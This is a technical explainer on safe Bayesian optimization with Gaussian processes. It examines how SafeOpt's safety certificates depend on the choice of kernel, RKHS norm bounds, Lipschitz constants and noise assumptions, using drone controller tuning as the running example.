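# How much safety guarantees rest on kernel choice, RKHS norm bounds and Lipschitz constants

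## What does a safety certificate from a Gaussian process assume?

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown system by experimenting on it, without running any experiment that would do harm. Engineers face this problem when they tune a robot on the real hardware, and doctors face it when they adjust an implanted stimulator, because they don't know beforehand which settings are harmful. One family of algorithms builds a statistical model of the system as measurements come in, and uses it to certify settings as safe before trying them. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best known of these algorithms, SafeOpt, and proved that, with high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting. That guarantee applies only when the assumptions of the proof hold.

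### A drone with two gains

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, used an extended SafeOpt to tune the position controller of a small quadrotor. The controller had two gains, which set how strongly the drone tilts in response to errors in its position and velocity. Each gain could range from −0.6 to 0.1. Positive gains certainly crash the drone, and gains much below the starting value of −0.4 make it unstable. The drone could fly with the starting pair, but it flew badly. In each experiment it had five seconds to move one metre sideways. The algorithm then scored the flight, updated its model and picked the next pair of gains. After 30 flights it had found a smooth, fast response, and none of the 30 settings had performed below the safety threshold.

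Each setting x has a safety score f(x), where the function f is unknown. A trial at x returns a reading y = f(x) + noise. The algorithm may only try settings where f(x) is at least a threshold h.

A certificate covers only f, the quantity that the engineer chose, and no theorem checks whether f is the quantity that matters for preventing damage. In a second experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a different controller and at first defined safety by tracking error alone. The algorithm chose increasingly aggressive settings, which track a target well in theory but amplify measurement noise, and the drone crashed. The team then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation rate, and the crashes stopped.

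### The model

A kernel is a function k(x, x') that gives the similarity of two settings. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')² / (2ℓ²)),

which equals 1 when the settings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls: to 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, and to 0.01 at three. Not every function of two points qualifies. As Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, the sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) must never be negative, whatever the points xᵢ and the numbers cᵢ. The sum is a variance in one use of the kernel and a squared length in another, so a negative value would make no sense.

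A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the values of f at any finite set of settings have a joint normal distribution, and the covariance of f(x) and f(x') is k(x, x'). Before any trial the mean is usually zero everywhere. Suppose that an engineer has made t trials at x₁, …, xₜ and collected the readings in a vector yₜ. Let Kₜ be the matrix of kernel values between the trial points, kₜ(x) the vector of kernel values between the trial points and x, and λ the noise variance that the engineer enters in the formulas. The updated prediction and its standard deviation are then

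μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ(x)² = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x).

After a single trial, and with k(x, x) = 1, these reduce to μ₁(x) = k(x₁, x) y₁ / (1 + λ) and σ₁(x)² = 1 − k(x₁, x)² / (1 + λ). Near x₁, the prediction is close to the reading and the standard deviation is small. Far from x₁, the prediction approaches 0 and the standard deviation approaches 1.

The formula for σ does not include the readings, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, the model's uncertainty depends on where the engineer has measured, not on whether the results were surprising. If f varies far more sharply than the kernel allows, σ is just as narrow as it would be for a well-behaved function. Berkenkamp and colleagues nevertheless fixed their kernel before the first flight and kept it. Refitting the kernel to data that the algorithm selected is known to work poorly, and it removes the assurance that the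 band around the prediction contains f. They set the length scale to 0.05 for both gains, judging that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 gives a very different flight.

### Bounds on the function and the noise

A GP describes a random function, but the drone has one fixed f. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the probability in SafeOpt's guarantee comes from the noise in the data, not from f. SafeOpt therefore needs a separate assumption to connect f to the kernel, and it assumes a bound on f's RKHS norm.

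Every kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel bumps, f = Σᵢ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ), where k(·, xᵢ) is the bump centred on xᵢ. The other members are limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a sum is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A single bump of height 2 has norm 2. Two bumps of opposite sign can be weighted so that f equals +1 at one setting and −1 at another. If the two settings lie one length scale apart, the weights are about ±2.5 and the norm is about 2.25. If they lie a fifth of a length scale apart, the bumps nearly cancel, so the weights must grow to about ±50 and the norm is about 10. The norm therefore rises with both the height and the roughness of a function. With a length scale five times shorter, two bumps could produce the same pair of values at a norm of 2.25, so a norm bound B is meaningful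 only for a specified kernel. Engineers also have little feel for B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, know of no way at present to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge.

The Lipschitz constant L limits how steep f can be, so that |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L · d(x, x') for all pairs of settings, where d is the distance between them. For some kernels, the norm bound B already implies a value for L. With the squared-exponential kernel above, f changes by at most B √(2 − 2k(x, x')) between x and x', which is never more than B · d(x, x') / ℓ. So L = B/ℓ is valid whenever the kernel and B are right, but SafeOpt still takes L as a separate input.

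The last assumption is that the noise ε is sub-Gaussian with some constant R, meaning that the average of exp(νε) is at most exp(R²ν²/2) for every number ν, whatever happened in earlier trials. In practice this means that the noise averages zero and that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise qualifies if it is normal or stays within fixed limits. On the drone, most of the noise came from small differences in where each flight started.

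### The rule, and one step by hand

SafeOpt puts a band around the prediction, from μ − βσ to μ + βσ. The multiplier β depends on B, R, the kernel and the failure probability δ, by a formula whose derivation can wait. The algorithm starts from a seed set S₀ of settings that the engineer already knows to be safe. In each round it certifies a new setting x' if some already certified x satisfies

(lower end of the band at x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h.

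SafeOpt also keeps the tightest band found so far at each point, so a setting never loses its certificate. It then considers the certified settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the widest band.

Suppose there is a single gain x on a grid with spacing 0.1, with h = 0, a length scale of 1 and B = 2, so that L = 2 is valid. Let R = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. The seed set contains only the gain 0, and the first trial at that gain returns 1.5.

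- The prediction at 0 is 1.5 / 1.01 = 1.485, and its standard deviation is √(1 − 1/1.01) = 0.0995.
- For δ = 0.1 the multiplier comes to about 5, so the lower end of the band is 1.485 − 5 × 0.0995 ≈ 0.99.
- A gain x' earns a certificate if 0.99 − 2|x'| ≥ 0, that is, if it lies within 0.49 of the seed.

After one flight, the safe set includes every gain on the grid from −0.4 to 0.4. The bands are widest at the two ends, so SafeOpt tries one of them next. Suppose it tries 0.4 and measures 1.3. The prediction there is now 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.097, and the multiplier has risen to about 5.5, so the lower end of the band is 0.77. This extends the certified range 0.38 to the right of 0.4, which adds grid points up to 0.7 to the safe set.

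The certificate depended heavily on the choice of L. If the true slope had reached 4, f(0.4) could have been 0.99 − 1.6 ≈ −0.6, which is a crash, and the first calculation would have been the same. Choosing a very cautious L doesn't solve the problem. With L = 20, even a perfect measurement of 1.5 at the seed certifies only gains within 0.075 of the seed, which is less than one grid step, so the algorithm never leaves its starting point.

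### Why the rule is safe

Berkenkamp and colleagues give the full safety argument for several safety functions at once. For one function, the argument is as follows.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, f lies inside the band at every setting and in every round. This step uses the kernel, the bound B and the condition on the noise.
2. In round zero the safe set is the seed set, and all of it is safe. This is the seed premise.
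3. Suppose that a later round certifies x' on the strength of x. By step 1, f(x) is at least the lower end of the band at x. By the Lipschitz premise, f(x') is at least f(x) − L · d(x, x'). Together with the rule, this gives f(x') ≥ h.
4. By induction over the rounds, every certified setting is safe. SafeOpt tries only certified settings, so it never tries an unsafe one.

Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1, because the band must hold for every setting and every round at once. If it held with 95 per cent probability for each trial separately, the chance of at least one miss over 30 independent trials would be 79 per cent. SafeOpt's proof instead uses a single event, with probability at least 1 − δ, that covers the whole run. Given that event, the remaining steps are deterministic.

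Step 3 relies only on a true lower bound at x, not on x being safe. The seed set matters for two other reasons. The algorithm needs somewhere to make its first trial, and SafeOpt sets the lower end of the band to h at every seed point before any measurement. If a seed point is actually unsafe, that bound is false and can keep the point certified even after a low reading, so SafeOpt may try it again. The error does not spread to other settings as long as the band is otherwise valid, because a lower end of exactly h leaves no margin from which to subtract L · d(x, x').

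The Lipschitz premise is the one the safety proof does not need. Sui and colleagues pointed out that the algorithm could also certify a setting whenever that setting's own band lies above h, and that this test alone can be used in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that the algorithm is still safe with this test alone, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) builds its safe set the same way. In the worked example, this version certifies gains only up to 0.2 after the first flight, compared with 0.4 under the Lipschitz rule. Dropping L also makes it hard to prove that the algorithm will eventually explore everything it safely could, and it makes safety depend entirely on the band.

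The exact assumptions vary between papers. In the 2015 theorem, B bounds the squared norm, the multiplier is the square root of β, and the noise stays within a known limit, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues allow sub-Gaussian noise. The assumptions have changed little since. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still lists an initial safe set, a function from the RKHS, Lipschitz continuity and sub-Gaussian noise, and adds that the derivations rely on a norm bound and a correct kernel. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with policies that control a system over time, also assumes a known kernel and a known B. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without any structure a safe measurement at one setting implies nothing about any other setting.

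| Premise | What it means for the drone | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel k | How far one flight is informative about other gains | Step 1: σ can be too small, and f can leave the band |
| Norm bound B | A cap on how high and how jagged the safety score can be, relative to k | Step 1: β is too small |
| Lipschitz constant L | The most the score can change per unit of gain | Step 3: a neighbour of a safe gain can crash |
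| Sub-Gaussian noise, R | The scatter between identical flights, with no wild outliers | Step 1: a freak reading can lift the band above f |
| Seed set S₀ | Gains that the engineer already knows will fly | Step 2: the first flight can crash, and the unsafe gain can stay certified |

The failure probability δ covers only the chance that noise which behaves exactly as assumed still makes the band miss f. It does not cover any of the failures in the last column. In a 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function with δ = 0.01. When the formula used the true norm, no run tried an unsafe point. When it used a norm of 2.5, which is too low for this function, 1,338 runs did, compared with the about 100 that δ would have allowed.

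## Where does the confidence bound come from, and how wide is it?

Step 1 of the safety argument, that the band contains f, rests on a theorem. In the modern form of the theorem, if B and R are valid for the chosen kernel, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for every setting x and every round t, where

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √( log det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Both log and ln mean the natural logarithm, and det is the determinant of a matrix. The engineer computes it from the settings tried so far. This formula gave the multipliers of about 5 and 5.5 in the earlier example with a single gain.

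### Splitting the error in two

The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the readings, μ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with weights w = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x). Since yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, the error of the prediction has two parts:

f(x) − μ(x) = [ f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ) ] − Σᵢ wᵢ εᵢ.

The bracket is the bias, the error that would remain if every reading were exact. The last sum is the contribution of the noise.

To bound the bias, the proof uses the defining property of an RKHS: the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the kernel bump k(·, x). The bracket is therefore the inner product of f with the function r = k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and it can't exceed the norm of f times the norm of r. The norm of r measures how badly the bumps at the tried settings imitate the bump at x. Expanding it with the formula for the norm gives

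σ(x)² = ‖r‖² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ².

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so ‖r‖ is at most σ(x), and the bias is at most B·σ(x). This step involves no probability. Although σ(x) is a standard deviation from a model of random functions, it is also informative about one fixed function because it bounds the worst error that any function of norm 1 could cause.

The same identity bounds the noise when the engineer has fixed all the settings in advance. The weights are then fixed numbers, so the sum Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ is sub-Gaussian with constant R√(Σᵢ wᵢ²), which is at most Rσ(x)/√λ. For any one setting x, a standard tail bound gives the multiplier B + (R/√λ)√(2 ln(2/δ)), which does not grow with the number of trials. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) describe this case, which they call offline, in *Open Problem*. Covering all settings at once adds a term under the root that grows only like d ln n, where n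 is the number of trials and d is the number of parameters being tuned.

### Why choosing settings from earlier readings matters

SafeOpt can't use that argument, because it picks each setting based on the earlier readings. Those readings contain noise, so the settings, and therefore the weights, depend on the noise.

For example, suppose that a gain has a true score of 0, and that each reading there is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The engineer takes one reading. If it is +1, she moves on to another gain, and if it is −1, she takes one more. Her average reading at this gain ends up as +1 half of the time, 0 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time. The expected value of that average is +0.25, although each reading has expected value 0, so her rule makes the gain look safer than it is on average.

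A valid multiplier must allow for how many times the engineer checks the band, as well as for the choice of settings. If the noise is normal and the engineer keeps measuring one gain forever, the average will eventually differ from the true value by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

### A bet against the noise

The tool that solves both problems is a self-normalised martingale inequality. It starts from an algebraic bound on the noise part,

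|Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ| ≤ (σ(x)/√λ) · √Q, with Q = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε.

Only σ(x) depends on the setting x, so a single bound on Q covers all settings. The inequality is called self-normalized because Q measures the accumulated noise on a scale that the tried settings determine.

The bound on Q comes from an imaginary gambler who bets on the noise.

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and picks a function g. When the algorithm has chosen its next setting xₛ but the noise εₛ has not yet occurred, the gambler places a bet that multiplies the wealth by exp( g(xₛ)εₛ/R − g(xₛ)²/2 ). Because the noise is sub-Gaussian with constant R, this factor averages at most 1. It does so however the algorithm chose xₛ, since the choice came before the noise.
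2. Wealth that never becomes negative and never grows on average is a nonnegative supermartingale. Ville's inequality, a classical result, limits the chance that such a wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The word "ever" covers all rounds at once, so the proof needs no further correction for repeated looks.
3. The most profitable g would match the noise, which nobody knows beforehand. So the gambler spreads the starting stake over all functions g, in the proportions of a GP with kernel k/λ. The total wealth still never grows on average, and it works out to exp(Q/(2R²)) / √det(I + K/λ).
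4. With probability at least 1 − δ this wealth stays below 1/δ in every round. Taking logarithms gives Q ≤ R²( log det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ), and putting this into the bound on the noise part gives the second term of β.

Spreading the stake over many possible bets thus widens the bound by adding the log det term. The GP in step 3 is used only to divide the stake, and the proof doesn't assume that f was drawn from it. The theorem allows any positive λ, whatever the true noise variance, but the engineer must choose λ before seeing any data, because the gambler must divide the stake before the first bet.

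*On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) bases its proof on this kind of mixture, with the kernel k where step 3 has k/λ. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) proves the version for general λ, first for finitely many coordinates of the function space and then by passing to the limit.

### Information gain

The log det grows with the number of trials, but it grows much faster when the trials test gains far from those already tried. With λ = 0.01 and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, one trial gives ln(1 + 1/0.01) = 4.6. Thirty trials at the same gain give ln(3,001) = 8.0. Thirty trials at gains so far apart that the kernel between them is nearly zero give about 30 × 4.6 = 138.

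Half of the log det is the information that the readings would carry about the function values if f were a draw from the GP and the noise were normal with variance λ, as Metelli, Drago and Mussi (2025) explain in *Generalized Kernelized Bandits*. The information gain γ is the most information that any placement of t trials could yield. Theorists prefer γ because they can bound it before a run. With the squared-exponential kernel, γ grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1). With Matérn kernels, a common family for rougher functions, it grows roughly like t^(d/(2ν+d)), where ν is the kernel's smoothness parameter. With two gains and ν = 1.5, that is t^0.4, so a run a hundred times longer has a γ about six times larger and a √γ about 2.5 times larger.

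### What the formula gives in numbers

Suppose B = 10, R = 0.01, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, and the log det is 15 after the trials so far. Then 2 ln(1/δ) is 9.2 and R/√λ is 0.1, so the noise part of β is 0.1 × √(15 + 9.2) ≈ 0.5. Adding B gives β ≈ 10.5, so the norm bound that the engineer assumed makes up about 95 per cent of the multiplier.

If the noise is ten times larger, with R = 0.1, the noise part rises to 4.9 and β to 14.9. The norm bound still accounts for two thirds of β.

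In the first case, the width of the band depends far more on B than on the failure probability δ. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises β from 10.49 to 10.58, less than one per cent, whereas doubling B to 20 nearly doubles the band. An engineer can therefore claim a far more impressive δ while barely widening the band.

λ affects the width of the band through both the multiplier β and σ. The table gives the half-width, βσ, after a single trial, with B = 10, R = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and the squared-exponential kernel.

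| λ | β | Half-width at the tried setting | Half-width half a length scale away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 1.03 | 5.0 |
| 0.0001 (= R²) | 14.3 | 0.14 | 6.7 |
| 0.000001 | 58.0 | 0.06 | 27 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, β rises almost sixfold, while the band at the tried setting becomes more than a hundred times narrower. Between tried settings, the band starts to widen once λ is small. An engineer who compares two multipliers without comparing their values of λ learns very little about which band is more cautious.

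### How the bound improved

The first version came from research on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues proved it in 2010 for their algorithm GP-UCB, which always tries the setting whose band reaches highest. Their proof needs noise within a known limit, and sets λ to the square of that limit. As Chowdhury and Gopalan quote it, the multiplier is

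√( 2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ) ).

With B = 10, γ = 7.5, t = 30 and δ = 0.01, the 2010 bound gives β of about 1,075, while the modern formula gives 14.9 for noise of the same size. If k(x, x) = 1, a function whose norm is at most 10 can't exceed 10 in absolute value anywhere, and the engineer knows this before any flight. A band with β = 1,075 therefore adds nothing wherever σ is above 0.01. Durand, Maillard and Pineau (2017), in *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization*, call the 2010 bound "quite loose". The original SafeOpt paper of 2015 nevertheless uses it.

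A much better bound was already available. Chugg and Ramdas trace the self-normalised method to work by Víctor de la Peña and co-authors in the 2000s in *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration* (2026). In 2011, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári made the method well known among bandit researchers, for functions linear in a finite number of features. Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis extended it to infinitely many features, which kernels such as the squared exponential require. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that the central papers on kernel bandits did not cite the thesis.

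Chowdhury and Gopalan therefore derived a new inequality in 2017. Their multiplier is

B + R√( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

It allows sub-Gaussian noise and removes both the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm. The theorem sets λ to 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of trials, so the multiplier is small but σ is large. The first row of the table shows how little one accurate reading helps when λ is close to 1.

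This version still contains γ, a maximum over every possible placement of the trials. Published bounds on γ mostly describe how fast it grows, but an engineer needs a number. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) replaces the maximum with the log determinant of the actual kernel matrix. This works because a certificate only has to be computed after the data have arrived, when the settings are known. The multiplier therefore can't be computed before the run.

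Fiedler and colleagues tested the theorem on 50 artificial functions of norm 2. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy readings, and the band contained the whole function every time. Their multipliers for the squared-exponential kernel ranged from 4.20 at δ = 0.1 to 4.88 at δ = 0.0001. These values match the paper's printed formula, which omits the factor 1/√λ. With that factor and their λ of 0.5, the multipliers would be at least 5.1 to 6.1. The band was therefore narrower than the theorem requires but never failed, which suggests that the theorem has slack on functions of this kind. The test is weaker evidence about the worst function of norm 2, because random sampling may never produce it, as they also warn.

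In 2023 Whitehouse and colleagues gave their simpler proof of the thesis result and credited Abbasi-Yadkori. Hamish Flynn and David Reeb published tighter bounds for the same setting in 2024. That year, Fiedler and colleagues combined two results from the thesis into an explicit multiplier and ran SafeOpt with it. They noted that the multiplier seemed never to have been published in that form.

Anyone who copies the formula should check it against a proof, because printed versions differ:

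- The missing 1/√λ in the 2021 theorem makes the noise part ten times too small when λ = 0.01. The 2024 paper restores the factor.
- A corollary in the paper by Whitehouse and colleagues has 1/δ inside the inner square root, although the theorem it follows from has it outside. An engineer who used the corollary with δ = 0.01 would have a proven failure probability of only 0.1.
- The first preprint of the 2024 paper omits the square root on the determinant. This counts the log det twice, so the band is wider than it needs to be and still valid.

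### Can the band be much narrower?

The offline multiplier for a single setting has no log det term, but the multiplier for settings chosen along the way does. In 2021, Vakili and colleagues asked whether this difference is real or only a weakness of the proofs. They expected that a better proof could replace √γ with a term that grows like d ln n. They were concerned with regret, the total reward an algorithm loses by not always choosing the best option. With the extra √γ, the standard analysis of GP-UCB can fail to show that the average loss per trial approaches zero for Matérn kernels.

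Whitehouse and colleagues repaired much of that analysis differently, by keeping the √γ and letting λ grow with the length of the run. This helps regret over long runs, but it is poorly suited to certificates after a few flights, as the first row of the table suggests.

In 2023, Tor Lattimore gave the first strong evidence against the conjecture by proving that the inflation is unavoidable in an idealised, continuous-time version of the problem. The proof did not settle the original question, because the estimation error in its construction occurred in a direction that matched no actual setting, and the set of available settings grew with the number of trials.

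Hu and Simchi-Levi (November 2026) settled the discrete problem in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* by proving that, for some kernels, every valid multiplier of this form must grow at least as fast as B + (R/√λ)√(γ + ln(1/δ)), up to a constant factor. The modern bound therefore has the right growth rate, and no proof can remove the √γ for all kernels.

The construction has two coordinates, a, which runs from −1 to 1, and b, which goes around a circle. The true function is f(a, b) = −B·a, and the kernel allows any linear function of a plus a periodic function of b. An adversarial rule picks the settings by visiting the same evenly spaced values of b twenty times and computing each a from the noise in earlier readings. The noise then lines up with a, so it accumulates in the estimated slope instead of averaging out as it normally would. With probability at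 least 6/11, the error at one setting fixed in advance exceeds a constant times (B + (R/√λ)√γ) standard deviations. On this example, any valid multiplier computed from the data must often be just as large.

Two features limit what the result means for a drone. First, the hostile rule must know f to separate the noise from the readings, and no safe exploration algorithm knows f, so a bound that used how SafeOpt chooses its settings might still be narrower. Second, the constants in the proof are so loose that, for a fairly rough wobble and λ = 0.01, they guarantee the effect only after billions of trials.

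The question remains open for a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel alone, and engineers mostly use those kernels. The answer matters less for the squared exponential because its γ grows slowly.

### What the width costs

The engineer has to fly a certified setting repeatedly to narrow the band there and give the Lipschitz rule a margin. After n flights at one setting, σ there is about √(λ/n). Bringing the lower end of the band to within 0.5 of the prediction therefore takes about λβ²/0.25 flights, so doubling the multiplier β quadruples the number of flights.

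With λ = 0.01 and β = 14.9, that is about nine flights. If the engineer could fix the settings in advance, the multiplier would be 13.3 and seven flights would be enough, so choosing the settings adaptively adds about two flights. In a longer run with a log det of 150, β would be 22.6 and the number would rise to about twenty. With the 2010 multiplier it would be about 46,000, which helps explain why engineers didn't use the theorem's value.

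Some bandit algorithms avoid the penalty by fixing a batch of settings, measuring all of them before looking at the results, and applying the offline bound within the batch. Vakili and colleagues note that this works if the algorithm resets its GP at the start of each batch. Resetting discards the earlier readings, which matters little in a long simulation but matters a lot for a drone that gets only 30 flights in total.

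Repeating flights at the same setting does not shrink the other part of the width. Between the tested settings σ stays large, and the band there is at least Bσ on each side. Suppose the engineer knows that the score at one gain is exactly 1.5, and that the threshold is 0. With the squared-exponential kernel and B = 2, a neighbouring gain passes the test on its own band if it lies within 0.67 length scales. With B = 10, the distance falls to 0.15 length scales. Neither figure depends on the noise or on δ. Fiedler and colleagues warned in 2024 that conservative bounds can stop exploration completely, and a cautiously large guess at B is enough to cause this even with the best multiplier available.

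## Is the unknown function a random draw or a fixed function of bounded norm?

The norm bound B made up most of the multiplier in the examples above, and engineers have no reliable way to find it. They can avoid it by assuming that f is a random draw from the GP used as the model. The band then needs neither B nor the information gain and is often much narrower, but it comes with a different guarantee.

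### What the probability ranges over

The guarantee described so far is frequentist, meaning that f is fixed and the probability 1 − δ is taken only over the noise. In the Bayesian guarantee, f is also random, and the probability is taken over both f and the noise.

Suppose a factory makes drones whose safety scores f differ slightly, and δ = 0.01. The Bayesian guarantee allows the band to miss f on every run for one drone in a hundred, as long as it never misses for the other 99. The frequentist guarantee rules this out for any drone whose f has norm at most B, because the band may miss in at most one run in a hundred for each such drone. It does not cover drones whose f has a larger norm.

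The blog post *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) points out that Bayesian inferences automatically have the right frequencies when averaged over the assumed prior and the assumed data distribution. The Bayesian 99 per cent is therefore the share of the factory's drones for which the band holds only if the drones vary as GP draws do. For a single drone, it measures how confident the engineer should be in the band, given the prior.

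### Why a draw has no finite norm

For the kernels that engineers normally use, a draw from a GP has infinite norm under the same kernel with probability one, so a guarantee that assumes a bounded norm under that kernel does not apply to it.

To see why, split the kernel into patterns. A continuous kernel on a closed and bounded range of settings can be written as

k(x, x') = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x').

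The functions φᵢ are the kernel's eigenfunctions, which typically run from slow waves to ever faster ripples. The eigenvalues λᵢ are positive weights that shrink towards zero. (They have nothing to do with the noise variance λ.) A member of the RKHS and a draw from the GP are both sums over these patterns:

- An RKHS function is f = Σᵢ aᵢ √λᵢ φᵢ, and its squared norm Σᵢ aᵢ² is finite.
- A GP draw is f = Σᵢ zᵢ √λᵢ φᵢ, where the zᵢ are independent standard normal numbers.

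The squared norm of a draw would therefore be Σᵢ zᵢ². Each zᵢ² averages 1, so the first N terms sum to N on average, and the total grows without limit. With B = 10, the first hundred terms already sum to B² on average. The draw itself stays at a reasonable size because the weights λᵢ make the fast ripples tiny, but the norm divides those weights out, so every ripple counts equally.

Kanagawa and colleagues caution that this growing average is not yet a proof, because the partial sums converge to the draw in a weaker sense than convergence in the RKHS norm. The proof can be completed with two facts from their monograph. Multiplying the draw by φᵢ, integrating, and dividing by √λᵢ gives back zᵢ, and the same calculation gives the only possible coefficients of an RKHS function. So if the draw were in the RKHS, its squared norm would have to be Σᵢ zᵢ², which is infinite with probability 1 by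 the law of large numbers.

Brownian motion, the path of a particle pushed about by random collisions, illustrates this. Its kernel on the interval from 0 to 1 is min(x, x'), and its RKHS contains the functions that start at 0 and have a finite squared norm ∫ f'(x)² dx. The straight line f(x) = x has norm 1. If we join n equally spaced points on a Brownian path with straight lines, each rise has variance 1/n over a distance of 1/n, so the squared norm averages n. This average grows without limit as we add points. The path itself is too rough to have a finite norm, so it lies outside the RKHS.

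### Driscoll's law and the larger space

As *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026) recounts, this classical result led the mathematician Michael Driscoll to ask whether the draws lie in the RKHS of some other kernel. His 1973 theorem gives a test for any second kernel r whose RKHS contains that of k, provided the draws are continuous. A draw lies in the RKHS of r with probability 1 if the squared norms of the pieces √λᵢ φᵢ under r have a finite sum, and with probability 0 if the sum is infinite. The theorem is called a zero-one law because no such kernel gives a probability in between.

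If r = k, every piece has norm 1, so the sum is infinite and the draws fall outside the RKHS of k. If r has the same eigenfunctions but larger eigenvalues ρᵢ, the sum is Σᵢ λᵢ/ρᵢ, which is finite if the ρᵢ shrink slowly enough.

*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), an earlier review by Kanagawa and the same co-authors, presents a generalised form of the theorem, and the later monograph uses it to describe a suitable larger space. It replaces each λᵢ by λᵢ^θ, with θ between 0 and 1, a construction due to Ingo Steinwart. If this "powered" kernel is well defined, its RKHS contains the draws exactly when Σᵢ λᵢ^(1−θ) is finite. The result differs by kernel:

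- For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and d parameters, the draws lie in the RKHS of a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν' whenever ν' is below ν − d/2. With two gains and ν = 2.5, ν' must be below 1.5.
- For the squared-exponential kernel, any θ below 1 works. The draws are infinitely differentiable and only just miss the original RKHS.
- For Brownian motion, no power works. The powered kernel exists only if θ is above 1/2, and it holds the draws only if θ is below 1/2.

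An engineer who believes that f is a draw could therefore still use the frequentist theorem with a rougher kernel. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and two gains, the information gain then grows at least like t^0.4 instead of t^0.29. The engineer also still needs a norm bound, and although each draw has a finite norm in the rougher kernel's larger space, no single B bounds the norms of all draws.

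### The Bayesian band

If f is a draw, the proof of a valid band is far shorter than the betting argument. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, the GP-UCB paper, proved it for a finite set D of settings. For round t the multiplier is

√( 2 ln( |D| t² π² / (6δ) ) ),

where |D| is the number of settings. The paper uses β for the quantity under the outer root, so a reader who copies its β as a multiplier gets a band that is far too wide. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) prints the same constants.

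1. Fix a round t and a setting x. Given the earlier readings, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The chance that it lies more than c standard deviations from μ(x) is at most exp(−c²/2).
2. Add up this chance over all |D| settings.
3. Allow round t a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²). These shares sum to δ over all rounds, because the sum of 1/t² is π²/6. Solving for c gives the multiplier.

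For t = 20 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 6.0 with 1,000 settings and 7.1 with a million. The rest of SafeOpt's safety argument is unchanged, so with this band the algorithm avoids unsafe settings with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over draws of f.

Step 1 holds however the algorithm chose its settings. The engineer who repeats a flight only after a bad reading makes a gain with a true score of 0 look too good on average. That bias remains under the Bayesian model, but errors in the other direction, at gains with other true scores, cancel it when averaged over the prior. The Bayesian band avoids the log det term because it averages over f.

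| | Bayesian band | RKHS band |
|---|---|---|
| The function f | A draw from the GP with kernel k | Any fixed function with norm at most B |
| The noise | Normal, with variance exactly λ | Sub-Gaussian with constant R; any λ chosen in advance |
| What the probability ranges over | f and the noise | The noise |
| Inputs besides k, λ and δ | The number of settings | B and R |
| Cost of choosing settings from earlier readings | None | The log det term |

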